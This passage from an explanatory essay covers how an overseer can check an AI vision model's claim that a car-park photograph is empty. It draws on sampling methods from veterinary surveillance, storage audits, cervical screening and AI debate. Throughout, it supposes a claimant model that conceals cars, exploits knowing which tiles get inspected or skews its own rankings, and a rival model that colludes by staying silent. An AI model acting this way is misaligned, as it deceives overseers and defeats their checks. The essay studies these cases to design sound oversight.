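Most cars lie in only one tile, so one overlooked car usually means one false verdict, and the first row applies. A car in the strip that two tiles share can make both verdicts false. Smaller tiles don't help, because the sample must still include 95% of them, which is 335 of the 352 tiles in the grid that Gemini needs for small cars.

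These figures assume that the checker never misses a vehicle. If it finds only 90% of the vehicles that the claimant missed, the chance of catching a single false verdict is 0.9 times the chance of drawing it. Inspecting ten of the 63 tiles then catches it 14% of the time. Inspecting all 63 catches it 90% of the time, so no sample can reach 95%.

With several false verdicts, multiplying once is too pessimistic, because the sample may include more than one and the checker needs to notice only one of them. If *r* is the checker's detection rate, Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives a good approximation:

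1 − (1 − *r* · *n*/*N*)^*d*

With 24 inspections, six false verdicts and a 90% detection rate, the result is approximately 92%. The exact figure is 93%, and 27 inspections would raise it above 95%.

### How vets show that a herd is healthy

Sergeant's formula comes from veterinary medicine, where exporters and governments often have to show that a herd is free of a disease without testing every animal. Cannon and Roe published a widely used approximation in 1982. *Sampling Methods*, a chapter of a veterinary textbook, gives it as:

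*n* = [1 − (1 − *a*)^(1/*d*)] × [*N* − (*d* − 1)/2]

Here *a* is the required chance of detection, *N* is the size of the herd and *d* is the number of infected animals. For 63 tiles, the formula gives 59.9 inspections with one false verdict and 23.8 with six, which round up to the exact answers.

Cannon and Roe's formula assumes a perfect test. *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) derives an exact formula for a herd of limited size and an imperfect test. For each possible number of infected animals in the sample, it multiplies the probability of drawing that number by the probability that the test misses them all, then adds the results. This is awkward to calculate by hand, so Cameron and Baldock released a program with the formula. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green,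 2024) offers a newer one.

An imperfect test can increase the number of samples needed. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the example of a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected, and a swab test that detects 80% of infections. A 95% chance of detecting at least one infection takes 79 swabs, compared with 63 for a perfect test.

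Vets can often manage with far fewer samples because infections spread. According to *Sampling Methods*, a herd with only one sick animal is rare, and earlier testing might show that bovine tuberculosis typically affects 5% to 10% of the cattle in an infected herd. A vet can plan a survey to detect that level and accept that it would probably miss a single case. To be certain that a herd of 5,000 pigs is free of atrophic rhinitis, a vet would have to examine the snout of virtually every pig.

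Vets can usually ignore the case of a single infected animal, because infection spreads. In the car park, a single vehicle is the most common case after an empty one. If the photographs contain an average of 0.5 vehicles, and the vehicles arrive independently, 77% of the photographs with any vehicle contain exactly one.

How quickly the sample must grow also depends on whether the targets are assumed to be a fixed number or a fixed share of the total. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US agriculture department, considers a test that detects 86% of infections. If ten animals in a herd are infected, detecting the infection takes 59 samples in a herd of 200 and 300 in a herd of 1,000. If 10% of the herd is infected, 33 samples are enough for a herd of 1,000 or 100,000. An overseer worried about one hidden car is assuming a fixed number,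 so the number of inspections must grow in proportion to the area searched.

### What a clean sample rules out

If six of the 63 tiles have false verdicts, examining 24 tiles at random has a 95% chance of exposing at least one of them. Finding no vehicle in those 24 tiles therefore doesn't justify saying with 95% confidence that the photograph is empty. The *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) likewise defines confidence as the probability of detecting an infection if the population has it, and notes that this depends on the level of infection assumed.

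The overseer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than six of the 63 verdicts are false. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* recommends similar wording for herds, stating that the share of infected animals is below the level the survey was designed to detect. Such a limit can be loose. According to the Slovenian government's *Statisticna tabela* (GOV.SI), if 100 animals in a herd of 1,000 test negative, up to 29 of the herd could still be infected.

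A random sample can put an upper limit on the share of false verdicts, but it can't show that there are none, which a claim of absence requires.

Even the limit holds only if the tiles are drawn at random. *Sampling Methods* warns that without a random draw, nobody can say how much confidence to place in a clean result. Its example is pigs examined at slaughter, which may look healthy because the sick ones died earlier. An overseer who has the most suspicious tiles inspected may find more errors, but can't use the results in these formulas without adjusting for how the tiles were chosen.

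### Is this photograph empty?

The overseer of a single photograph wants to know how much a clean sample adds to the claimant's all-clear. An empty photograph always passes an inspection, provided the checker raises no false alarms. A photograph with an overlooked vehicle passes with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance that the inspection catches it. If the overseer was already confident to degree *P* that the photograph was empty, the new confidence is:

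*P*/(*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *s*))

The claimant from the previous section misses 10% of vehicles in photographs that contain half a vehicle on average, and its all-clear is true 95.1% of the time. If any false all-clear hides one vehicle in one tile, and the checker finds 90% of the vehicles the claimant missed, then *s* = 0.9 × *n*/63 = *n*/70. Ten clean inspections raise the overseer's confidence from 95.1% to 95.8%, 24 raise it to 96.7%, and all 63 raise it to 99.5%.

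Most of the confidence in the claim comes from the claimant's record and from how rarely vehicles appear. If the resurfacing crew will start work based on this one photograph, ten random inspections are hardly worth the checker's time.

### How often is the claimant wrong?

The same ten inspections are more useful to an overseer who receives many photographs and wants to know how reliable the claimant is overall. A thousand photographs give 63,000 verdicts, and the checker can estimate how many are false from a random sample. Suppose it examines 6,300 tiles, about six per photograph, and finds four false verdicts. The best estimate is about 40 false verdicts in the whole collection, although the true number could plausibly be between about 10 and 100.

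If a random sample of about 300 tiles contains no false verdicts, the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, as with seeded tiles. But a rate just under 1% could still mean about 630 false verdicts among the 63,000 tiles. If each were in a different photograph, the claimant would have wrongly cleared 63% of the photographs.

The claimant could even have answered "absent" every time without looking. A thousand photographs averaging half a vehicle each contain about 500 vehicles, so it would be wrong on only 0.8% of the tiles. A random sample of 300 tiles would miss every error about 9% of the time. Seeded tiles would expose the claimant much sooner, because every one contains a vehicle.

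The overseer may prefer to limit the share of photographs wrongly cleared. If ten of the 1,000 are wrong, the checker must examine 258 whole photographs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. *Sampling Methods* gives the same number for ten sick pigs in a herd of 1,000. At 63 tiles per photograph, that is 16,254 inspections, about the same as the 16,300 or so needed when drawing single tiles from the whole collection. This assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and that each bad photograph has one false verdict.

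Frequent checks also give errors more chances to go undetected. If 100 photographs a month each contained six false verdicts, inspecting 24 tiles in each would still find none of them in about five photographs. APHIS suggests raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% for a check done this often.

### Does the risk of being caught deter false reports?

A check can also discourage a claimant from concealing a vehicle, even if it would probably miss that vehicle. Suppose the claimant gains *G* from a false report that nobody catches and loses *L* from one that the checker catches. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the expected result of a false report is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. It is negative, so lying doesn't pay, when:

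*L*/*G* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

For one concealed car and the 90% checker, *p* is *n*/70:

| Inspections | Chance of being caught | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | more than 69 |
| 5 | 7% | more than 13 |
| 10 | 14% | more than 6 |
| 35 | 50% | more than 1 |

Ten inspections barely changed the overseer's confidence in a single photograph, but they can deter a lie if the penalty is more than six times the gain. A claimant that conceals one car in each of 20 photographs has only a (6/7)²⁰ ≈ 4.6% chance of going undetected in all of them.

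The calculation assumes that the claimant weighs gains and losses before reporting. An operator can withdraw or retrain an AI model after a false report, but this deters the model only if the prospect affects what it reports now. A penalty also does not help when the claimant honestly fails to see a car.

Heavy penalties also make the checker's false alarms more harmful. With a false alarm rate of 1% per tile, inspecting ten tiles would lead to an honest claimant being wrongly accused in 9.6% of empty photographs. The overseer should have another checker confirm any reported vehicle before imposing a penalty. But confirmation lowers *p*, because a procedure designed to avoid almost all false positives will detect fewer real cases, as APHIS notes. A claimant who fears the penalty might also answer "cannot tell" for every difficult tile, leaving more of the photograph unsearched.

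The timing of the draw matters as much as the penalty. If the claimant learns which ten tiles the checker will examine while it can still change its verdicts, it can report those ten truthfully and conceal a car in any of the other 53 without risk. The claimant must therefore hand over all 63 verdicts before a program draws the tiles, using random numbers that the claimant can't predict. The claimant may know that ten tiles will be inspected, but the program must make a fresh draw for each photograph, because a claimant could learn positions that never change.

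### Spot checks of stored files

Computer scientists use the same order of events to check that a storage company still has a customer's files. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) introduced a way to do this without downloading the file. Before uploading the file, the customer divides it into blocks and calculates a tag for each. The customer can then delete the file and keep only a small key. Later, the customer names some random blocks, and the server must use those blocks and their tags to calculate a short proof. If the server is missing any of those blocks, it can produce a valid proof only by guessing the missing data, and a refusal to answer counts as lost data.

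In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese and colleagues give the example of a file with 10,000 blocks, 1% of them corrupted. Checking 460 random blocks finds at least one corrupted block more than 99% of the time. But if only one block is corrupted, the same check finds it 4.6% of the time.

Whether random checking is good enough depends on why the server might cheat. A company that deletes files to sell the same space twice has to delete a lot before it gains much, and random checks will catch it. A company that wants to hide an accident may have lost only a few blocks. That can still be serious for the customer, because changing a single bit may ruin an encrypted file.

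Ateniese and colleagues solve the problem of small losses with an error-correcting code, which adds spare blocks calculated from the original ones. In one of their examples, each group of 100 blocks gets eight extra blocks, and any 100 of the resulting 108 are enough to recover the group. The customer can therefore repair the loss of up to eight blocks from a group, and a loss too small for the checks to find is usually small enough to repair.

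The server must not know which blocks belong to the same group. If it did, it could destroy data by deleting nine blocks from one group. This code expands a file of 100,000 blocks to 108,000, so 460 random checks would detect that deletion only about 4% of the time. The customer therefore assigns blocks to groups in a secret order, then shuffles and encrypts the extra blocks. A server that deletes blocks without knowing the groups has to delete many before nine are likely to come from the same group, and by then random checks will probably have found the loss.

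Ateniese and colleagues express the server's chance of success as:

P(attack) = P(damage) × (1 − P(detection))

The code makes damage unlikely when the server deletes few blocks, and the checks will probably detect the deletions when it deletes many. In simulations with 12 extra blocks for every 128 and 1,137 blocks checked, the chance of undetected damage stayed below 0.00001, however many blocks the server deleted.

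In the car park, a single false verdict makes damage certain, and ten inspections by a perfect checker leave an 84% chance that nobody notices it. An error-correcting code added to the photograph's file would only protect its pixels from loss. Someone could calculate spare verdicts to correct a false one only if they already knew the right verdict for every tile.

In some physical samples, a small signal spreads enough to make it easier to detect. Another method in the paper on salamander shipments is to test the water in which the animals travel, which carries genetic material from all of them. If the water is well mixed, every sample contains traces from any infected animal. With three infected salamanders, and only a 5% chance that a given sample reveals each one, 20 samples give a 95% chance of detection, whatever the size of the shipment. By contrast, a parked car affects only a small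 patch of the photograph, so inspecting other parts can't reveal whether it is there.

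## Choosing which tiles to inspect

A random draw ignores any evidence of which tiles are likely to hide a vehicle. If someone could pick out the one false verdict, a single inspection would expose it, whereas a random sample must cover 60 of the 63 tiles to have a 95% chance of catching it. The overseer can't see the photograph, so something that can see it must choose the tiles. This could be a program that ranks tiles by how suspicious they look, a second model that looks for the claimant's mistakes, or the claimant itself, deciding where to zoom in.

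### Ranking by suspicion in cervical screening

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have ranked areas of each slide by suspicion for more than 20 years. A screener looks through a microscope at thousands of cells on a slide for a few abnormal ones that could be anywhere. Cytyc's *Imaging System* describes how the company's ThinPrep Imaging System shortens this search. The machine scans the slide and selects 22 fields of view, partly by how dark the cell nuclei are, and a motorised microscope takes the screener to each. If all 22 look normal, the screener reports the slide as negative without looking at the rest. If any looks abnormal, the screener examines the whole slide.

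Cytyc tested the system at four American laboratories. Screeners read each slide in full and then, 48 days later, with the machine's help. Specialists decided the true result wherever the two readings differed. Assisted reading found 82.0% of the slides with any abnormality, compared with 75.6% for full reading. For slides with low-grade or worse changes, assisted reading found 79.2% and full reading found 79.7%. That difference, like the one for high-grade or worse changes, was too small to rule out chance. The machine could not read 7.1% of slides, mostly because of air bubbles, and people read those in full.

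The specialists also checked a random 5% (428) of the 8,550 slides that were negative on both readings, and found mild abnormalities on three. That suggests about 60 abnormal slides among the 8,550, or nearly 9% of all the abnormal slides in the study. If errors in the two readings had been independent, only about 4% of the abnormal slides would have been missed both times. The estimate is based on only three slides, but it fits the general pattern that cases that are hard for one reader tend to be hard for others.

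A larger trial was less favourable. In *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), screeners in Manchester read 48,271 slides both in full and with machine-selected fields, using either ThinPrep or a competing system called FocalPoint. With the machines, they read 60% to 80% more slides a day but detected 8% fewer cases of the precancerous changes that doctors treat. Screeners also said that assisted reading was more monotonous. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the screener the abnormal cells and the screener had not recognised them. An overseer could therefore have prevented only a minority of the misses by improving the ranking.

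FocalPoint can also rank whole slides and mark the least suspicious as needing no human review. It marked 22% of slides this way, and they contained only 3.1% of the detected disease, about a seventh of what a random 22% would have contained. Machines may therefore be more useful for choosing which photographs to skip than which parts of a photograph to show.

Other studies differ on whether selecting fields helps. Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*, read 1,500 slides both manually and with the machine, and reported 20% more high-grade changes with the machine. *Does the ThinPrep Imaging System increase the detection of high-risk HPV-positive ASC-US* cites one laboratory that reported 38% more and another study that found the two methods equivalent. The results may differ because many of these studies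 counted what screeners reported on the slides, while Kitchener and colleagues counted disease that doctors later found in the women.

The ranking software has since improved. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, compared the 22-field system with an AI successor that shows the screener a gallery of selected cells. Average review time fell from 138 to 70 seconds. Readers agreed with the original diagnosis on 74 of 87 abnormal slides with the new system and 66 with the old one, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the eight researchers work for the manufacturer. ReachMD, a medical education outlet, reports that another AI system raised readers' sensitivity by 14.3 percentage points and cut the median reading time from 175 to 30 seconds.

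### Ranking the tiles of the car park

Suppose a vehicle detector scores all 63 tiles and the checker inspects the ten with the highest scores. If the detector puts 80% of the vehicles that the claimant missed into those ten tiles, and the checker recognises 90% of them, the inspection catches a single false verdict 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. Inspecting ten random tiles would catch it 14% of the time. If the checker finds no vehicles in the ten highest-scoring tiles, the overseer's confidence that the photograph is empty rises from 95.1% to 98.6%. Reaching the same confidence with random tiles would take 51 inspections.

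The figure of 80% has to describe the vehicles that the claimant missed, which may be much harder to find than vehicles in general. For example, if the claimant misses ten of 100 vehicles, a detector could put 95 of the 100 into its top ten tiles and still find only five of the missed ten, because the five it ranks too low could all be ones the claimant missed. To measure the detector's success on missed vehicles, the overseer needs a collection of vehicles that the claimant has overlooked, and gathering enough may take many photographs.

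The claimant should not score the tiles. If it overlooked a car, it will probably give that tile a low score, and if it is hiding one, it can rank that tile last. Even if an outside detector scores the tiles, a claimant that knows how the detector behaves could hide only the cars that the detector would miss. The overseer can guard against this by reserving some inspections for lower-ranked tiles chosen at random. Two random inspections per photograph catch little in any one photograph, but over 1,000 photographs they add up to 2,000 checks of tiles that would otherwise go uninspected.

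### A rival that names a tile

A second model, the *rival*, can search the photograph for false verdicts. The claimant gives it the 63 verdicts, and the rival either reports a vehicle, giving its tile and position, or raises no objection. The checker inspects any tile the rival names. If the tile contains a vehicle, the claim is false. Otherwise, the objection fails after one inspection.

This works because one confirmed car is enough to refute a claim of absence.

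The idea comes from debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Only one debater can win, and they hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy. In their image experiment, a program acted as judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters, one of them honest, chose the pixels.

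For the car park, the overseer can treat the rival's silence as evidence only if three things are true.

The rival has the same limits on target scale and crowding as the claimant, so to see the car it also needs tiles at a sufficient size, one per call. If it receives only the shrunken photograph, it will rarely find a 20-pixel car, so its failure to report one is very weak evidence that none is present.

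The rival also needs an incentive to report any vehicle it finds. The overseer can reward it for confirmed vehicles and penalize it for false objections, but the penalty should be small, because a false objection uses up one inspection and a missed vehicle may do far more harm. If the rival gains nine points for a confirmed vehicle and loses one for a false objection, it benefits on average from naming any tile to which it assigns more than a 10% chance of containing a vehicle. If the penalty were also nine points, that threshold would rise to 50%. With no penalty, the rival will always name its most suspicious tile, which is equivalent to a ranking that stops after one tile.

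Rewards may fail if the two models cooperate. A rival that gains more from protecting the claimant than from exposing it can stay silent or deliberately name an empty tile, and both look like genuine failures to find anything. The overseer can test for this with an old photograph in which someone has already found a car. It marks the car's tile "absent" in the list it sends to the rival and records whether the rival objects. Unlike pasting in a car, this changes no pixels, so the rival can't detect the test from signs of editing. The rival could still recognise the photograph, and cars that someone has already found may be easier to find than average.

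Finally, the rival must not miss the same cars as the claimant. If each model misses 10% of cars and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the rival detects only 45% of the cars that the claimant missed. The table compares the methods for a photograph with one false verdict, assuming the checker detects 90% of the missed cars.

| Method | Inspections | Chance of catching the false verdict | Confidence that the photograph is empty if nothing turns up |
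|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random tiles | 10 | 14% | 95.8% |
| Ten top-ranked tiles, which hold 80% of missed cars | 10 | 72% | 98.6% |
| Rival that notices 80% of missed cars | 0 or 1 | 72% | 98.6% |
| Rival that notices 45% of missed cars | 0 or 1 | 41% | 97.0% |
| All 63 tiles | 63 | 90% | 99.5% |

Even the weaker alternative does better than inspecting ten tiles at random, and it takes almost none of the checker's time. It can't replace inspecting every tile, though, because nobody looks at the tiles it doesn't flag.

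### Debate with a judge who cannot see

The experiment by Adhikari and Lapata shows how much the last condition can matter. Each model defended only its own answer, so two models debated only when they disagreed. When they agreed on a wrong answer, the text-only judge had no sign of the error.

On a yes/no question, two models that are both wrong always agree. One of the three question sets, MME, consists entirely of such questions, which makes it possible to estimate how many errors went undebated. The four models were wrong on an average of 24.8% of the 2,374 questions. The number of debates implies that a pair of models disagreed on about 28.5% of them. For two models with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ that disagree on a share *D* of questions, the share on which both are wrong is:

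(*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *D*)/2

The average over the six pairs is (49.6% − 28.5%)/2, or about 10.6%. Independent errors would have given about 6.1%. So around 43% of a typical model's errors were shared with its opponent and could not have come up in a debate. MME covers much more than finding objects, so the figure for a current claimant and rival could be quite different. But "Is there a vehicle in this tile?" is still a yes/no question, and if both models miss a car, both will report it absent.

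Debate helped when it took place. Models persuaded the judge roughly in proportion to their accuracy, whereas in consultancy, where one model argues alone, three of the four persuaded the judge far more often than they were right. But Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with an invented description can still mislead the judge, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the picture. Sending one disputed tile to a checker provides that access. The checker can look for the car, so the overseer doesn't have to decide whose description of the tarmac sounds more convincing.

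Kenton and colleagues found that debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. The results were mixed when the debaters and the judge had the same information. An overseer who can't see the photograph is in the first situation, which is more favourable to debate.

### Errors that nobody can locate

A rival may know that a claim is false without being able to name the place where it fails. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano raised this objection to debate in 2020, calling it "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion out of steps that each look plausible, and its opponent may not find the faulty one. The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a critic of a sound but complicated argument can't point to a faulty step either.

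The objection is weak against the claim "there is no vehicle in this photograph", because a rival that has seen a car can point to where it is. If the rival only suspects that there is a car, the overseer has at most 63 tiles to inspect. A complicated argument may have far more steps, and checking any one of them may require another argument.

Choosing which tiles to inspect is harder when a claim is not local. Suppose the claimant's tile counts add up to 299 vehicles, but the barrier at the entrance shows that 315 are inside. A rival that knows about the barrier can say that the total is wrong, but not which tiles have the missing vehicles. If those 16 vehicles are in 16 different tiles, random inspection works well, because ten tiles have a 96% chance of including at least one with a wrong count. Inspecting single tiles may not help at all with the faint stain from a leaking pipe, and the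 rival would have to point to a wider view.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way to address the general problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their method, one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the single faulty step. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small changes in these estimates don't change the answer much.

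A claim of absence over many tiles fits that condition poorly. If each of 63 tiles is independently empty with probability 99.9%, the chance that the whole photograph is empty is 94%. At 99% per tile, it is 53%. A difference of less than one percentage point per tile can determine whether the claim is worth accepting, so the estimates would have to be extremely precise. With only 63 tiles, inspecting them is simpler.

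### Models that choose their own crops

A zoom agent is a vision-language model that can enlarge parts of an image before it answers. Shi and colleagues compared four such agents with fixed tiles on architectural drawings. On the 14 large drawings, the GPT-5.6 agent had an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.91 when the same model used fixed tiles. The Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent scored 0.95, compared with 0.90 with tiles, though that difference could be due to chance. The Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL agents counted the symbols as accurately as the same models did with tiles, but failed because of the position errors described earlier.

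GPT-5.6 used an average of 11.4 zooms per drawing, and on several drawings it began by laying a regular grid of crops over the whole sheet, so it did not succeed by guessing where to look. When Shi and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time, they found that most of the model's gain came from enlarging the symbols. The drawings contained symbols, so the experiment doesn't show how thoroughly an agent searches a picture that has none.

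An agent looking for any one vehicle can stop as soon as it finds one, but if the car park is empty, it has to search the whole photograph to support a claim of absence. It may instead zoom in on only three dark patches, find that they are drains, and report that there are no vehicles. The overseer can detect this if a program logs every crop. For example, eleven crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels cover at most 24% of the photograph, and the overseer should count the rest as unsearched unless an overview showed it at a large enough scale.

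### What an empty photograph costs to search

Shi and colleagues prove that no choice of crops can avoid this work. The simplest version of the proof assumes that adding a car changes the model's response only if a crop shows the whole car at some target scale *S* or more. It also assumes an agent that answers correctly with probability at least 1 − δ on every photograph, with or without a car.

If a copy of an empty photograph has one car added at a place *x*, the model's responses have the same probabilities for both photographs until the agent looks at *x* closely enough, so until then the agent behaves in the same way on both. On the empty photograph, the agent finishes without looking closely enough at *x* with some probability *p*. It is equally likely to finish that way on the copy, with the same answers. No answer is right for both photographs, so the two error probabilities add up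 to at least *p*. Each is at most δ, so *p* is at most 2δ.

This applies to every place where a car could be. On an empty photograph, the agent must therefore look closely at an average of at least 1 − 2δ of the possible area. Each original pixel costs *S*²/*m*² visual tokens, where *m* is the width of the car in pixels, so the expected number of tokens is at least:

(1 − 2δ) × (area where a car could be) × *S*²/*m*²

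For 20-pixel cars, a threshold of 1.5 and an error rate of 5%, that is about 240,000 tokens, or 90% of the minimum for a complete scan. The agent may find a real car with its first crop, but it can't save many tokens when there is no car.

Real models don't have a sharp threshold, since recall rises gradually with target scale. A second version of the proof replaces the threshold with a curve *f*(*S*), which limits how much a car shown at scale *S* can change the model's response. The bound then depends on the highest value of *f*(*S*)/*S*², written κ, which measures how much recognition a token can buy. If a policy finds a car placed at random in an area *A* with probability *R*, and makes no false reports, its expected cost on photographs without that car is at least:

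*R* · *A*/(β · κ · *m*²)

The factor β is slightly above 1 for large crops and accounts for cars that cross a crop's border. If *f* rises at least as fast as *S*² until it reaches 1 at a scale of 1.5, κ is 1/1.5². In that case, with 1,024-pixel crops, the agent needs at least 247,000 tokens for a 95% chance of finding a 20-pixel car, and at least 130,000 for a 50% chance. Halving the tokens roughly halves the chance that the agent could have found a car.

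The full formula also accounts for false reports, because an agent could "find" every car without looking by listing positions all over the photograph. With 20-pixel cars, each position covers only about 314 square pixels, so the agent would need to list more than 150,000 positions to cover the whole photograph.

The bound fails for a model whose recognition rises more slowly than *S*². The overview shows a 20-pixel car at a scale of about 0.20 and uses about 1.8% of the tokens of a complete scan. If recognition rises with *S*², the overview can reveal the car at most 1.8% of the time, which is no more than its share of the tokens. If recognition rose in proportion to *S*, the limit would be 13%, and spreading tokens thinly over the whole photograph could be worthwhile. Shi and colleagues leave the question of which case applies to measurements of each model.

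A rival built on a vision-language model also has to search every tile before its failure to flag one counts as evidence that nothing is present. A small detector that ranks the tiles may need much less compute, but it still has to process the whole photograph. Choosing tiles well can therefore spare the checker most of its inspections, but only because the rival or detector has already searched the whole photograph, and the overseer has to trust that search or measure its miss rate.

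The search can be smaller only if the overseer knows something that the proof doesn't assume. If a site plan shows that buildings without rooftop parking cover a third of the photograph, the area where a car could be falls by a third, and so does the bound. The proof also assumes that adding a car changes only the pixels inside the car's outline, but a car that arrives after fresh snow also leaves tracks hundreds of pixels long. An agent could find those tracks at a much coarser scale and follow them to the car, though this would miss any car parked before the snow fell.
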